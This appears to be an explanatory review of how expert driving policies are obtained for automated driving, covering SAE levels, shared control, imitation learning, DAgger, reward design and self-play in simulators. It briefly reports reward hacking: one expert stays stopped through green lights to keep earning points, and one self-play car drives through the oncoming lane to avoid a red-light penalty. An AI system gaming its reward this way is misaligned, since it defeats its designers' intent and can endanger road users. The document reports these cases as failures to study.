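# Human takeover and shared control in automated driving, and why good expert driving policies are hard to obtain

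## The basic terms of policies, teachers and control

Automated driving is the use of sensors and software to do some or all of the driving of a road vehicle. During development, and in most cars on sale, a person or a second program watches the software and can correct it, much as an instructor does in a driving lesson. In a car with dual controls, the learner steers, accelerates and brakes, while the instructor has a second brake pedal and takes over when a mistake could cause an accident. Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) modelled a training method on this kind of lesson in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*. They point out that the learner gains both from driving freely and from seeing how the instructor gets the car out of trouble.

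The same arrangement occurs in training runs and on public roads. In a training run, usually in a simulator, a program that cannot yet drive well has the controls, and a second program replaces its actions when they look dangerous. On public roads, a customer switches on a driver-assistance system and then has to watch the traffic and correct the system's mistakes. The customer acts as the instructor without being trained for the job, and the software may learn nothing from the corrections. Developers employ safety drivers to do similar work, supervising vehicles under test.

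### Policies, rewards and values

A policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the vehicle perceives to an action or a planned path. Researchers write it as π(a|s), the probability of taking action a (such as a given amount of steering or braking) in situation s. Much of the remaining vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error to raise a numerical score. The reward is the score for a single step. A designer decides in advance what raises it, such as progress along the route, and what lowers it, such as a collision.

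The return is the sum of all the rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow road. Each second at the cyclist's pace earns 1 point, each second at a faster pace earns 2, and a collision subtracts 20. Hanging back for three seconds earns 1 point each second. Squeezing past earns 2, then 2, then −20 when the car hits an oncoming van. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, hanging back returns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 and squeezing past returns 2 + 1.8 − 16.2 = −12.4. With γ = 0.2, squeezing past scores higher, 1.6 against 1.24, because a collision two seconds away subtracts only 0.8 points. Driving therefore needs a γ close to 1. At γ = 0.99, a steady reward of 1 point per step adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100 points, and the factor 1/(1 − γ)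 also appears in the mathematical guarantees that researchers prove about teachers.

The value V(s) is a policy's expected, or average, return from situation s onward. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the vehicle takes action a now and follows the policy afterwards. If the example ends after three seconds, Q is 2.71 for hanging back and −12.4 for squeezing past. A policy that hangs back nine times in ten and squeezes past otherwise has a value of 0.9 × 2.71 − 0.1 × 12.4, or about 1.2.

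Both quantities depend on the policy as well as the situation, because the same gap in traffic is worth more to a driver who can use it. A teacher's Q for a learner's action therefore measures how well things would go if the teacher drove from then on. Outside toy examples, nobody knows the true Q, so a second neural network estimates it from recorded driving, and the estimate can be wrong.

### Teacher, student and the policy that actually drives

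The student policy is the one being trained, and the teacher policy intervenes in its driving or demonstrates to it. A teacher need not drive well, as Xue, Peng and colleagues make explicit in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (2023). An expert policy, human or machine, drives well enough for others to copy it or rely on it. Peng and colleagues assumed in a 2021 paper that they had an expert policy, but Xue and colleagues wrote in 2023 that a well-performing teacher is "expensive or even impossible" to obtain in many real settings.

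At each step of training, teacher and student both propose an action. The intervention function T(s) decides which of them the vehicle carries out: T(s) = 1 puts the teacher in charge, T(s) = 0 the student. The result is the behaviour policy, the mixture that actually drives:

π_b(a|s) = T(s) π_t(a|s) + (1 − T(s)) π_s(a|s)

Here π_t is the teacher, π_s the student and π_b the behaviour policy. T(s) is always 0 or 1, so one of the two terms is always zero and the car follows a single policy in each state. If the teacher would pass a stopped lorry on the left and the student would pass it on the right, the car takes one side or the other, whereas averaging their actions could steer it into the lorry.

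In the system that Peng and colleagues built, the switch depends on both the situation and the student's proposed action. If the student's proposals in some situation are acceptable 70% of the time, the student drives 70% of the time in that situation and the expert drives the rest, with only one of them driving at each step. Other designs switch based on the estimated value of the student's action, and the choice between these criteria matters a good deal when the teacher is weak.

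The return of the behaviour policy measures how well the car drove during training with the teacher's help, and it can differ greatly from the return of the student alone. If the teacher controls the car at every step, the return will be excellent even if the student has learned nothing. Researchers therefore also track the intervention rate, the share of steps in which the teacher is in control, and test the student with the teacher switched off to see what it has learned. A student driving alone also meets situations that the mixture of student and teacher seldom reached, a mismatch called distribution shift.

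### Who must notice a failure, and who must respond

The usual vocabulary for road vehicles comes from *J3016* (2021), a standard published by the engineers' association SAE International. The International Organization for Standardization publishes a technically equivalent text, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, which it has marked for revision. The standard sorts automated features into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automation wherever a typically skilled person could drive). Levels 2, 3 and 4 differ in who must notice when something goes wrong and who must respond.

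| Level | What the system does | Who must notice | Who must respond | Role of the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | The person | The person | Driver |
| 3 | All the driving, under set conditions | The system; the person too, if the vehicle has an obvious breakdown | The person | "Fallback-ready user" |
| 4 | All the driving, under set conditions | The system | The system | Passenger |

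A Level 2 system recognises only some of the objects and events on the road, so it can steer towards something it has not detected and give no warning. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, staged such a silent failure in a driving simulator. The automated car followed a path that crossed a motorcyclist's, no alarm sounded, and only the driver could prevent the crash.

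At Level 3 the person may stop watching the road. The system monitors itself and its "operational design domain", the conditions it was built for, such as types of road, speeds and weather. When it reaches its limits, it issues a takeover request, a warning that the person must resume driving, and keeps driving for at least several more seconds. The person must stay receptive to such requests. SAE International distinguishes receptivity from monitoring with the example of a fire alarm, which people hear without having listened for it. The person must also be receptive to breakdowns that anyone in the seat would feel, even if the system issues no request. For example, they must react to a burst tyre that drags the car to the left, but need not notice that the glass has dropped out of a side mirror.

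A Level 4 system must handle its own failures. It might switch on the hazard lights, pull onto the shoulder and park, which puts the vehicle in what the standard calls a "minimal risk condition". It may ask a passenger to drive when the motorway ends, but if the passenger sleeps through the request, the car will still bring itself to a stop. Waymo's cars are the familiar example, and *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026) uses them.

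The mixed-policy formula also applies to these cars, with the person as teacher and the automation as student. At Level 2, the intervention function is the driver's vigilance. Nobody has written this function down, and it depends on how tired or bored the driver is as well as on the situation outside the car. At Level 3, the function has two parts, a request from the system and the person's response some seconds later. At Level 4, safety no longer depends on the human term in the formula.

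A feature's level records what the manufacturer designed it to do, and no test can measure that level. Under the standard's definitions, a person who improperly falls asleep at the wheel of a Level 3 car is still its fallback-ready user. A Level 4 prototype remains Level 4 while a safety driver supervises it, even though that driver must notice and respond to failures as a Level 2 customer must. The level is therefore no evidence that anyone is performing their assigned role. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, found a gap between what the standard offers and what its users understand and need, but they add that a clearly better scheme is hard to propose.

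Most systems on the market today are Level 2, according to George and colleagues, and carmakers have lately moved further in that direction. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reports that BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the revised 7 Series this year, and expects Mercedes-Benz to do the same with the S-Class and EQS. Cost, weak demand and liability all play a part. S&P Global places liability on the manufacturer from Level 3 upwards and on the driver below it. Hands-free "Level 2+" systems are selling instead. In an interview with SAE's magazine Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), one of the standard's drafters denied that any such level exists. The drafter has a point in that the driver must still notice a failure, even with hands off the wheel.

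### Switched and blended control

Shared control covers any arrangement in which two parties have authority over one vehicle. In switched control, one party drives at a time, as in the formula above. In blended control, both parties' inputs act on the vehicle at once.

George and colleagues built a switched and a blended steering system. In the switched system, which human-factors researchers call traded control, a driver who applied more than 0.2 newton metres of torque to the wheel got full control. Once the driver had stayed below that threshold for more than a second, the automation's torque gradually built up again. In the blended system, called haptic shared control, the driver and the automation both applied torque to the wheel throughout. If the driver pulls left with 2 newton metres while the automation pulls right with 1.5, the net torque is 0.5 newton metres to the left, and the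 driver feels the automation's resistance.

*Indirect Shared Control of Highly Automated Vehicles for Cooperative Driving* (2017) describes a way to blend control without the controller pulling on the steering wheel. The driver alone turns the wheel, and a controller transforms the steering angle before it reaches the vehicle. The driver is driving manually if the controller passes the angle through unchanged, and the vehicle drives itself if the controller's output does not depend on the driver's angle at all. Between these extremes, control is blended, and the driver's authority depends on how strongly the output follows the driver's input.

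Two research communities use the term "shared control" for different things. Xue and colleagues use it for switched control in the name of their method, Teacher-Student Shared Control. Human-factors researchers mostly mean blending. Sheridan and Verplank's early definition, quoted in *A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles Theory and Applications*, says that human and automation "work on the same task and at the same time". *Simultaneous Achievement of Driver Assistance and Skill Development* (2019) narrows this to one task through one input, such as the steering wheel, and reserves "cooperative control" for wider collaboration. *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) found little consensus on a definition even within human factors. SAE International strongly discourages using the word "control" without a qualifier, partly because "the driver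 does not have control" can wrongly suggest that the driver has lost all authority.

Confusing switched control with shared control has practical consequences. A safety guarantee for a switched system assumes that the teacher's action completely replaces the student's, so it does not apply to a car in which the two can apply opposing inputs at the same time. Similarly, a finding that drivers like a gentle pull on the wheel does not help anyone decide when a teacher policy should step in.

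Under either kind of control, the usefulness of such a supervisor depends on three things. The first is where the expert comes from. One influential method assumes an expert is available, but according to the paper on its successor, one may not often be. The second is what the expert's interventions teach. A teacher that steps in only when things look bad demonstrates how to get out of trouble, but shows much less of the ordinary driving that avoids it. The third is whether a person can be relied on to intervene. A teacher policy checks every step and does not tire. At Level 2, a driver has to be just as constant, even though, as George and colleagues observe, the automation has left the driver much less to do.

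## Human driving as a source of expert policies

Most licensed drivers go years without a serious crash, so human driving is the obvious source of an expert policy. Companies record thousands of hours of it and train networks to reproduce it. How well that works depends partly on how performance is measured, because an expert by one measure can fall short by another.

### Yardsticks for good driving

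The simplest measure of how well people drive is their crash rate. In 2013, US drivers had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, according to *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the US research organisation RAND. These figures cover all drivers. Alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes and distraction in 10%, so a policy that matches the average performs as well as a population that includes drunk drivers. The average also changes over time, from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to about 1.20 in 2024.

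Waymo, the robotaxi company, compares its software with a stricter benchmark, a model of a non-impaired driver with eyes always on the conflict (NIEON). No real person watches the road so constantly. Waymo's engineers place this modelled driver in a simulated reconstruction of a crash, work out when it would have reacted and what it would have done, and compare the outcome with that of their own software. The model starts from a conflict that has already begun, so it is a poor measure of the driving that keeps a car out of conflicts.

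Lawmakers have preferred to set the safety standard by describing a kind of driver. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, uses a "competent and careful" human driver to determine which collisions a system must avoid. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Such a driver is clearly better than average, but no statistics office records how many drivers fit this description or how often they crash.

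Suppose a child runs into the road from between two parked vans and a car hits her. In a crash rate, this is one injury among millions of miles. Under Waymo's model, the car is judged by whether an attentive driver who reacted as the child appeared could have stopped. A court thinking of a careful and competent driver might ask why the car was doing 30 miles per hour past vans that hid the pavement. A policy could therefore pass Waymo's test and fail the court's. Whichever standard a developer adopts, they can use it only to judge driving, not to give a learner an action to copy at every moment on an ordinary road.

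### Why proof takes so many miles

Crash rates have a further drawback, which is that deaths are too rare to count during testing. Kalra and Paddock worked out how far a car would have to drive without killing anyone to show that it is at least as safe as the average human driver. Let F be the car's chance of causing a death in any one mile. The chance of driving n miles in a row without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, n must be so large that a car with the human death rate would get that far without a death only 5% of the time:

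(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, with F = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸

For so small an F, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F, which gives

n = −ln(0.05) / F = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the required distance. At the 2024 death rate, that distance would be about 250 million miles. If one death occurs along the way, the required distance at the 2013 rate is about 435 million miles.

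That much driving would show only that the car is no worse than average. Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same hundred cars, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% improvement. A 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. Tests based on more common harms take much less driving. A car would have to cover 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that it matches the human rate of reported injuries, and 1.6 million without a crash to show that it matches the rate of reported crashes.

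*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), an SAE International technical paper, objects that the billion-mile estimates from RAND and others rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection does not apply to the 275-million-mile figure, which comes from the exact calculation above. Kalra and Paddock used the normal approximation only for cases with more than 30 expected failures, such as their 11-billion-mile test, which would involve about 99 deaths.

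A better objection is that the calculation ignores what engineers already know about the car. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, one contributor points out that nobody puts a car on the road knowing only its mileage, and would rather ask how much the test miles add to the engineers' existing confidence. If earlier evidence makes them 90% sure that a car has half the human death rate, and leaves a 10% chance that it has double the human rate, a hundred million miles without a death would raise their confidence to about 98%. The saving in test miles depends on the 90%, which has to come from other evidence. Both calculations also assume that the car stays the same, so a developer who changes the software has to argue that the old miles still count.

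Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and officials count the deaths, so a developer who copies human driving starts from behavior with a known fatality rate. But that rate is for the whole population, not for the particular drivers the developer copies or the network that learns from them.

### Copying recorded drivers

The simplest way to copy human driving is behaviour cloning, which researchers first applied to lane keeping in the 1980s. It treats driving as a prediction problem. A log of human driving pairs each situation s with the action a that the person took, and training adjusts a network to make those actions as probable as possible by maximising the average of log π(a|s) over these pairs. Many logs record the car's path but not the driver's steering and pedal inputs, so Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, searched for the steering and acceleration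 that would have produced the recorded path.

This procedure does not label actions as good or bad. If the recorded drivers follow the car ahead by one second, the network learns to do the same. A developer can reduce the problem by choosing whom to record. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), a Waymo study, used only demonstrations by safety drivers, totaling 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is more than 220 years of one person's work. The paper does not give the cost, but it describes collecting robot data in general as slow, human-driven work that requires time, vehicles and logistics.

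Careful drivers create a different problem. The better they are, the fewer near-misses their logs contain, and the fewer examples of how to recover from one. If Waymo's safety drivers had crashed at the average US rate, their 5.6 million miles would have included about eleven reported crashes and 0.06 deaths. Even turns and lane changes are scarce. Naumann, Gu and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) assembled over 8,000 hours of driving from more than ten countries for *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, of which 91.8% was lane keeping, 5.2% turns and 3% lane changes.

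A policy cloned from human driving logs that contain almost no recoveries is poorly prepared to correct its own mistakes. If it drifts half a metre towards the kerb, it has little relevant training data because the human drivers seldom drove there. It is therefore more likely to make another mistake, which takes it even further from the situations in the logs. Researchers call the mismatch between the situations a policy was trained on and those it encounters distribution shift, and they call the growing series of mistakes compounding error.

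In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell bounded how much worse a clone of a human driver can perform than the human. Let ε be the chance that the clone makes a mistake at any one step in the kinds of situation the human met, and let T be the number of steps in the trip. If each bad step adds a penalty of at most 1, the clone's total penalty exceeds the human's by at most an amount of order T²ε. One factor of T arises because the first mistake can come at any of the T steps, and the other because every remaining step may then go wrong.

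With ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, which is 100 seconds of driving at ten decisions per second, T²ε is 1,000. The trip has only 1,000 steps, so the bound guarantees nothing. The bound describes a worst case, and calculating the average directly gives a less extreme result. If the clone never recovers from its first mistake, an average of 368 of the 1,000 steps are bad, and 37% of trips contain no mistake at all. If it recovers at once from every mistake, the average is Tε, or one bad step. A trained network's ability to recover therefore matters far more than its error rate on the log might suggest. The gap between Tε and T²ε also widens on longer trips, since doubling the trip length doubles Tε and quadruples T²ε.

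### Asking a person for corrections

In 2011 Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell published DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), a method that brings the bound down to order Tε. Training begins with a behaviour clone. The clone then drives, alone or in alternation with the expert, and for every situation it gets into, the expert supplies the action the clone should have taken. These pairs go into the dataset, the network trains on everything collected so far, and the cycle repeats. After a few rounds the data include situations in which the clone drifted towards the kerb, paired with the expert's corrections.

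In the better bound, the error rate ε refers to the situations that the learner brings about, where a low rate may be harder to reach. The bound also requires that the expert can recover from a learner's mistake without much loss. A driver can easily correct a drift of half a metre, but can do little about a car that has entered a bend too fast on ice.

Supplying the expert's actions takes only computing time when the expert is a program, but it is hard for a person, as Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) explain in *HG-DAgger*. In one version of DAgger, the learner has full control, and the person's actions go into the dataset without affecting the car. The person might turn the steering wheel to avoid a parked van, see the car carry on towards it, and get no feedback on whether the correction was right. People steer by constantly adjusting to what the car does, so many would turn the wheel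 further, and the dataset would then record an exaggerated swerve as the expert's action.

In the other version, a weighted coin toss at each step decides whether the car follows the person or the learner. Because the car responds to the person only some of the time, the steering feels delayed to them. Kelly and colleagues compare the result to the oscillations that pilots can cause when they overcorrect an aircraft. People may also change how they drive to suit the strange controls, and the learner would then copy habits that they do not have in a normal car.

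Kelly and colleagues saw signs of this in a simulated task where a car had to weave between stationary vehicles on a two-lane road. The person's actions took effect 85% of the time in the first round, and this share fell to 85% of its previous value after each round. In later rounds, the DAgger policy's results became unstable. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent delay had made the labels worse, though they did not test this separately. Their own method lets the person take over and keep control for as long as necessary.

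They also trained policies on a real car. A safety driver monitored the vehicle at all times, while a second person supplied the expert's actions using a spare wheel and pedals. Collecting one stream of corrections therefore took two people, even though the only obstacles on the road were simulated.

### Adding a sense of what is dangerous

Another remedy is to tell the network outright which outcomes are bad. Lu and colleagues, most of them at Waymo, did this in 2022 with more than 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco. They trained a policy to maximise a weighted sum of two quantities, the expected return from reinforcement learning and the score for imitating the log:

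expected return + λ × average of log π(a|s)

The weight λ sets how much imitation counts. The deliberately simple reward penalized the policy for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the road's edge. The policy had to learn everything else about good driving, such as smoothness and the customs of the road, from the human examples. In familiar situations it could learn from both imitation and the reward, and in unfamiliar ones it relied mainly on the reward.

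To find hard cases, Lu and colleagues trained a separate network to predict which ten-second stretches of driving would end in a collision or near-miss if one of Waymo's planners drove them again in simulation. On the hardest stretches, combining imitation with reinforcement learning led to over 38% fewer failures (collisions or leaving the road) than imitation alone, though imitation did well on easy stretches. Reinforcement learning alone also did worse than the combination, and it produced swerves and abrupt acceleration.

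Lu and colleagues also tried training on only the hardest examples, and all the methods did best with the hardest 10% of the data. With only the hardest 1%, behaviour cloning became much worse, while the combined method held up. Learning what people prefer by imitation takes large amounts of data, so a developer cannot fix imitation simply by discarding the easy examples. The experiment was limited because the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and could not react to the policy.

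### What more demonstrations buy

Since 2025, much larger studies have measured how performance changes with the amount of human driving data. Naumann and colleagues trained networks on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving, doubling the amount each time. Each network received camera images and predicted the path the human driver would take over the next three seconds. More data kept reducing the error, but by less and less. They estimate that improving on the 8,192-hour result by 1% would take about 4,000 more hours, while a 3% improvement would take 29,000 and a 5% improvement 273,000.

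They fitted the error with a curve of the form

error = floor + β × (hours)ᶜ

where c is about −0.4, so the second term shrinks as the hours grow. With their fitted values, the floor lies only about 7% below the error at 8,192 hours, and no amount of data would take this network beneath it. The network's size accounts for part of the problem. A larger one reached the same accuracy with about 3,000 hours.

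A network that predicts a human's path well may still drive poorly, however. Naumann and colleagues also let their networks drive in a simulator, on two highway scenarios with little traffic, and measured the average distance before the car left the road. This distance rose with the training data up to 256 hours, then levelled off at around 1 kilometre. Neither a larger planning module nor images altered to resemble the simulator's helped. They attribute the plateau partly to distribution shift and suggest DAgger as one remedy. The plateau contradicts a later paper on data scaling, *DriveVLA-W0* (2025), which credits them with steady gains in simulated driving too.

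The Waymo study is more encouraging. Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models to predict the movements of several road users at once, then adapted the best of them to drive in simulation. Failures fell roughly as a power law of training computation, again with a constant floor. The two studies' results need not conflict, because the studies differ in many ways. Waymo's models received a processed description of the scene instead of camera images, and before each move they generated 128 possible plans and picked one that was close to the others and made good progress.

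Waymo counted a simulated drive as a failure if the policy caused a collision, or if it travelled much further or much less far than the human driver had. A policy that waited sensibly where the human had pushed in could therefore count as failing. The measure shows that larger models resemble safety drivers more closely, but it cannot show that they drive better than safety drivers.

Baniodeh and colleagues also looked for a cheaper source of data. Waymo's cars record the traffic around them, and a model can learn from those other drivers. Ten miles of observed driving were as useful for training as two or three miles of demonstration. Using this data could save a company many hours of paid driving, but the data would include the faults of ordinary drivers, which selecting safety drivers had kept out.

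### Whether the rare cases run out

Suppose a mattress falls off a lorry in front of a car once every 10 million miles. There is a 57% chance that a log of 5.6 million miles contains no such event. To collect a hundred examples, a company would need a billion miles of driving, which would take about 40,000 working years at the average speed in Waymo's log. Ten times as much data would cover events that are ten times as rare, but some events would always be too rare to appear in it.

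A policy that has learned to brake for obstacles in general can brake for a mattress even if it has never seen one. The case for relying on more data rests on this kind of generalisation, and Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested something close to it in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*. They trained behaviour clones on increasing numbers of nine-second scenes and found that simulated driving stopped improving much after about 20,000 scenes, or 50 hours. They then examined the networks' internal activity to see whether it contained predictions of where nearby vehicles would go.

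With more data, the networks got better at ignoring distant vehicles that did not matter, but in near-collisions they still identified the dangerous vehicle too late. When Jeon and colleagues removed other vehicles at random, which should have made the task easier, the policies drove worse. This suggests they had partly learned to rely on traffic that was irrelevant to the right action. When the researchers corrected a wrong prediction inside a network, its planned path usually became safer, so the planning was often sound but lacked a correct prediction to work from. These were small models trained on scenes without traffic lights, and a company's best system may well generalise better.

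So far, adding demonstrations has mostly made the uncovered cases rarer without eliminating them. More demonstrations improve ordinary driving, but each further gain requires more data. Careful selection makes better use of that data, as Lu and colleagues found with the hardest 10%. For situations that careful drivers hardly ever enter, the learner needs another training signal, such as a reward or corrections from a teacher when it makes mistakes.

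In *Learning from Human Driving*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) also argue for human correction, on the grounds that no fixed dataset can capture the variety of real traffic. In the CARLA driving simulator, human corrections raised the driving scores of three existing systems by 32% to 47%. But corrections, like demonstrations, take a person's time, and on a real road the car has to get close to danger before a person can show it how to recover.

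## Expert drivers made in simulation

Crashes in a simulator do no real damage, and a program can give corrections without a break, so researchers have tried to build an expert there instead of paying people to act as one. The simulator can also give the expert privileged information, meaning facts that the student cannot see, such as the exact position of a pedestrian behind a van. With these facts, the expert does not have to interpret camera images and only has to decide what to do.

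Much of the evidence comes from the CARLA simulator, where a policy's driving score is the percentage of the route it completes multiplied by a penalty factor. The factor starts at 1 and shrinks with every infraction. A car that completes 80% of its route with a penalty factor of 0.6 scores 48 out of 100.

### Rules written by hand

Several camera-based systems for CARLA learned from PDM-Lite, an expert built from hand-written rules. PDM-Lite searches the lane map for a route and bends it around stationary obstacles. It then uses the true positions and movements of other road users to predict collisions, and brakes if it predicts one. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) tested PDM-Lite on Longest6 v2, a set of 36 routes, each one to two kilometres long with 5 to 21 staged emergencies. PDM-Lite completed every route and scored 73.

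The rules need no training, but engineers must spend time writing them. PDM-Lite also reads the type and setup of each upcoming emergency from the benchmark's own software, information that no perception system could supply. It has special rules for some of these types. Jaeger and colleagues consider PDM-Lite more useful for labelling training data than as a planner, because they think it unrealistic to write such rules for every rare event. It also drives slowly, averaging 12.5 kilometres per hour.

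*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) reports that PDM-Lite's driving score drops to 36 on CARLA's Town13 benchmark, which has 38 types of emergency and routes averaging 12 kilometres. Part of the drop comes from the routes' length, since penalties multiply along the way. A distance-adjusted version of the score is 58.5.

Hand-written rules are harder to beat in everyday traffic. On nuPlan, a simulator that uses recordings of real traffic, a related rule-based planner called PDM-Closed scored over 92 out of 100. Every purely learned planner that Jaeger and colleagues compared with it scored lower, including their own.

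### Training on a reward

Reinforcement learning replaces the rules with trial and error, but someone still has to write the reward function. Roach, a widely used expert from 2021, earns points at every step for matching the desired speed, position and orientation computed by a simple rule-based planner. The desired speed at a red light is zero, so a stationary car keeps earning points until the light changes. Jaeger and colleagues found that Roach sometimes learned to stay stopped through a short green phase and wait for the next red one.

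Their own expert, CaRL, has a simpler reward:

reward = (percentage of route completed in this step) × (penalty factors) − T

Each penalty factor is 1 unless the car breaks a soft rule, such as the speed limit, which lowers the factor. The whole route is worth 100 points, so a car that covers 0.06% of it in one step earns 0.06 points, or 0.03 if it is speeding and the factor for speeding is, say, 0.5. A collision ends the drive, so the car loses the points for the rest of the route. T is a further deduction of 1 point for collisions and red-light violations. Standing still earns no points, which closes the loophole at traffic lights.

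The simpler reward gives a policy less guidance early in training. When each update of the network used 256 samples of experience, CaRL's reward led to a driving score of 21 and Roach's to 34. With 1,024 samples per update, CaRL's score rose to 38 and Roach's fell to 2, because the policy learned not to drive on many routes. Larger updates allow many simulators to run in parallel, so Jaeger and colleagues could train CaRL on 300 million steps in a week on one machine with eight graphics processors (GPUs), reaching a score of 64.

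In the same tests, Roach scored 22 and Think2Drive, a 2024 expert that trains using a learned model of its surroundings, scored 7. Jaeger and colleagues reproduced both experts themselves and tested them on a benchmark with much faster traffic than the one Roach's designers used. Roach's score rose to 34 when Jaeger and colleagues changed its training settings, so the reward does not explain all of the 42-point gap between CaRL and Roach.

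CaRL still scores below PDM-Lite, though it gets no advance notice of the emergencies. It misses some motorway exits, and other cars that jump red lights hit it from behind. Jaeger and colleagues trained and tested it in the same towns and on the same seven types of emergency, so its score does not show how it would cope in other towns or emergencies.

### Traffic made of copies

The other vehicles in CARLA follow hand-written rules, which limits what an expert can learn from them. In self-play, the other road users are copies of the policy being trained, so the traffic becomes more skilful as the policy does. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) used this method on a very large scale in Gigaflow, a simulator built at Apple.

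Gigaflow puts up to 150 road users at random on one of eight maps and gives each a destination, a size and its own reward weights. Depending on the weights, a driver may be cautious or run red lights. A single network with six million parameters controls all the road users and learns from all their experience. Each road user's copy of the network receives the nearby road layout and the positions and speeds of its neighbours, with some noise. It does not receive the neighbours' destinations or reward weights, so it has to allow for unpredictable behaviour.

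After 100 million steps of training, the cars left their lanes and crashed in a test where an obstruction forced several lanes into one, but after 100 billion steps they all merged reliably. A full training run takes a trillion steps, equivalent to 1.6 billion kilometres or 9,500 years of driving, and finishes in under ten days on one machine with eight GPUs. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues put the cost at less than $5 per million kilometres, so the run costs under $8,000, not counting the cost of the engineers who built the simulator.

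The resulting policy had never trained on human driving, but it beat the best specialised system on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, a simulator that replays Waymo's recordings. It collided 187 times in 44,097 Waymax scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined every collision and judged that the policy could have avoided five. Most of the others happened because the simulator's own vehicles swerved into the car or the scene began with a collision.

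They also report that the policy drives more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, whereas US drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. This comparison is weak evidence of superhuman driving because every other road user in the test was a copy of the same policy, with its reward weights set to put safety first, and the simulator added less noise than during training.

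A later experiment shows that even a careful driver's safety depends on the other drivers. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, used a similar method on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to run a real car. Near the end of training, 49% of collisions involved at least one vehicle whose penalty for crashing was in the bottom tenth of the range. If such vehicles crashed no more often than others, the figure would be about 19%.

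The Tartu policies scored about 30 on CARLA routes where Gigaflow scored 93. The comparison is uneven, since Sisask and colleagues used one GPU, networks a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, and 57 or 630 years of simulated driving. More training might close part of the gap, but several failures came from the reward or the rules of the simulator. In training, a red light was a line across the lane entering the junction, and the car lost points for crossing it. The car sometimes drove around the line through the oncoming lane, which accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations Sisask and colleagues inspected. Most of the rest arose because CARLA defines the offence differently from the training simulator.

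The policies also developed their own customs about who goes first. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 meetings between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a stop line. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases. Hiding the stop lines changed the outcome only once. Such a custom can be safe when both cars run copies of the same policy, but a human on the main road expects to go first.

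*SPACeR* (2025) names this divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. It rewards the policy for resembling a large model of human traffic. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) combines self-play with a small amount of human driving data. Another weakness is that Gigaflow's pedestrians move according to the same equations as its vehicles, as *SHRED* (2026) points out.

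### How a camera-based student copies the expert

An expert that needs the simulator's true description of the scene cannot transfer directly to a real car. *Pictura* (2026) notes that hardly any on-board sensors could supply what self-play policies use. Developers therefore distil the expert, which means training a student to reproduce its behaviour from sensor data. Researchers call this method "learning by cheating". As the expert drives through the simulated town using the true scene, the simulator renders what the car's cameras would show and stores these images with the expert's action or planned path. The student then learns to predict the action from the images by behaviour cloning. In the final test, the student drives without the expert or the true scene.

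The student loses much of the expert's skill in this process. Jaeger and colleagues trained a student called PlanT to imitate PDM-Lite, giving it the true outlines of the other road users, and it scored 62 on Longest6 v2. TransFuser v5, which also learned from PDM-Lite's driving but used a camera and a laser scanner (lidar), scored only 23. The two networks differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that much of the loss comes from replacing true outlines with sensor data.

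Better cameras would recover only part of it, because some of the expert's actions have causes that no camera can capture. Suppose the training data contain 100 approaches to a parked van, and in two of them a child is about to step out from behind it. The expert receives the child's position, so it brakes in those two cases and passes the van at 50 kilometres per hour in the other 98. The camera images are the same in all 100 cases until the child appears.

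Let s be the true scene and o the student's images. The best that a behaviour clone can do is to average the expert's actions over all the scenes that would produce the same images:

π_student(a|o) = Σ P(s|o) × π_expert(a|s), summed over all scenes s

Here P(s|o) is the probability of scene s given images o. In the example, the student learns to brake with a probability of 2%, whether or not there is a child. If it predicts a speed instead, and training minimises the squared error, it learns to pass every van at 49 kilometres per hour. Ten times as many recordings would give the same result. A careful person would pass all 100 vans at perhaps 30 kilometres per hour, but the expert never demonstrates this, because its input shows whether anyone is behind a van, and it doesn't slow down when nobody is there.

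### An expert with fewer privileges

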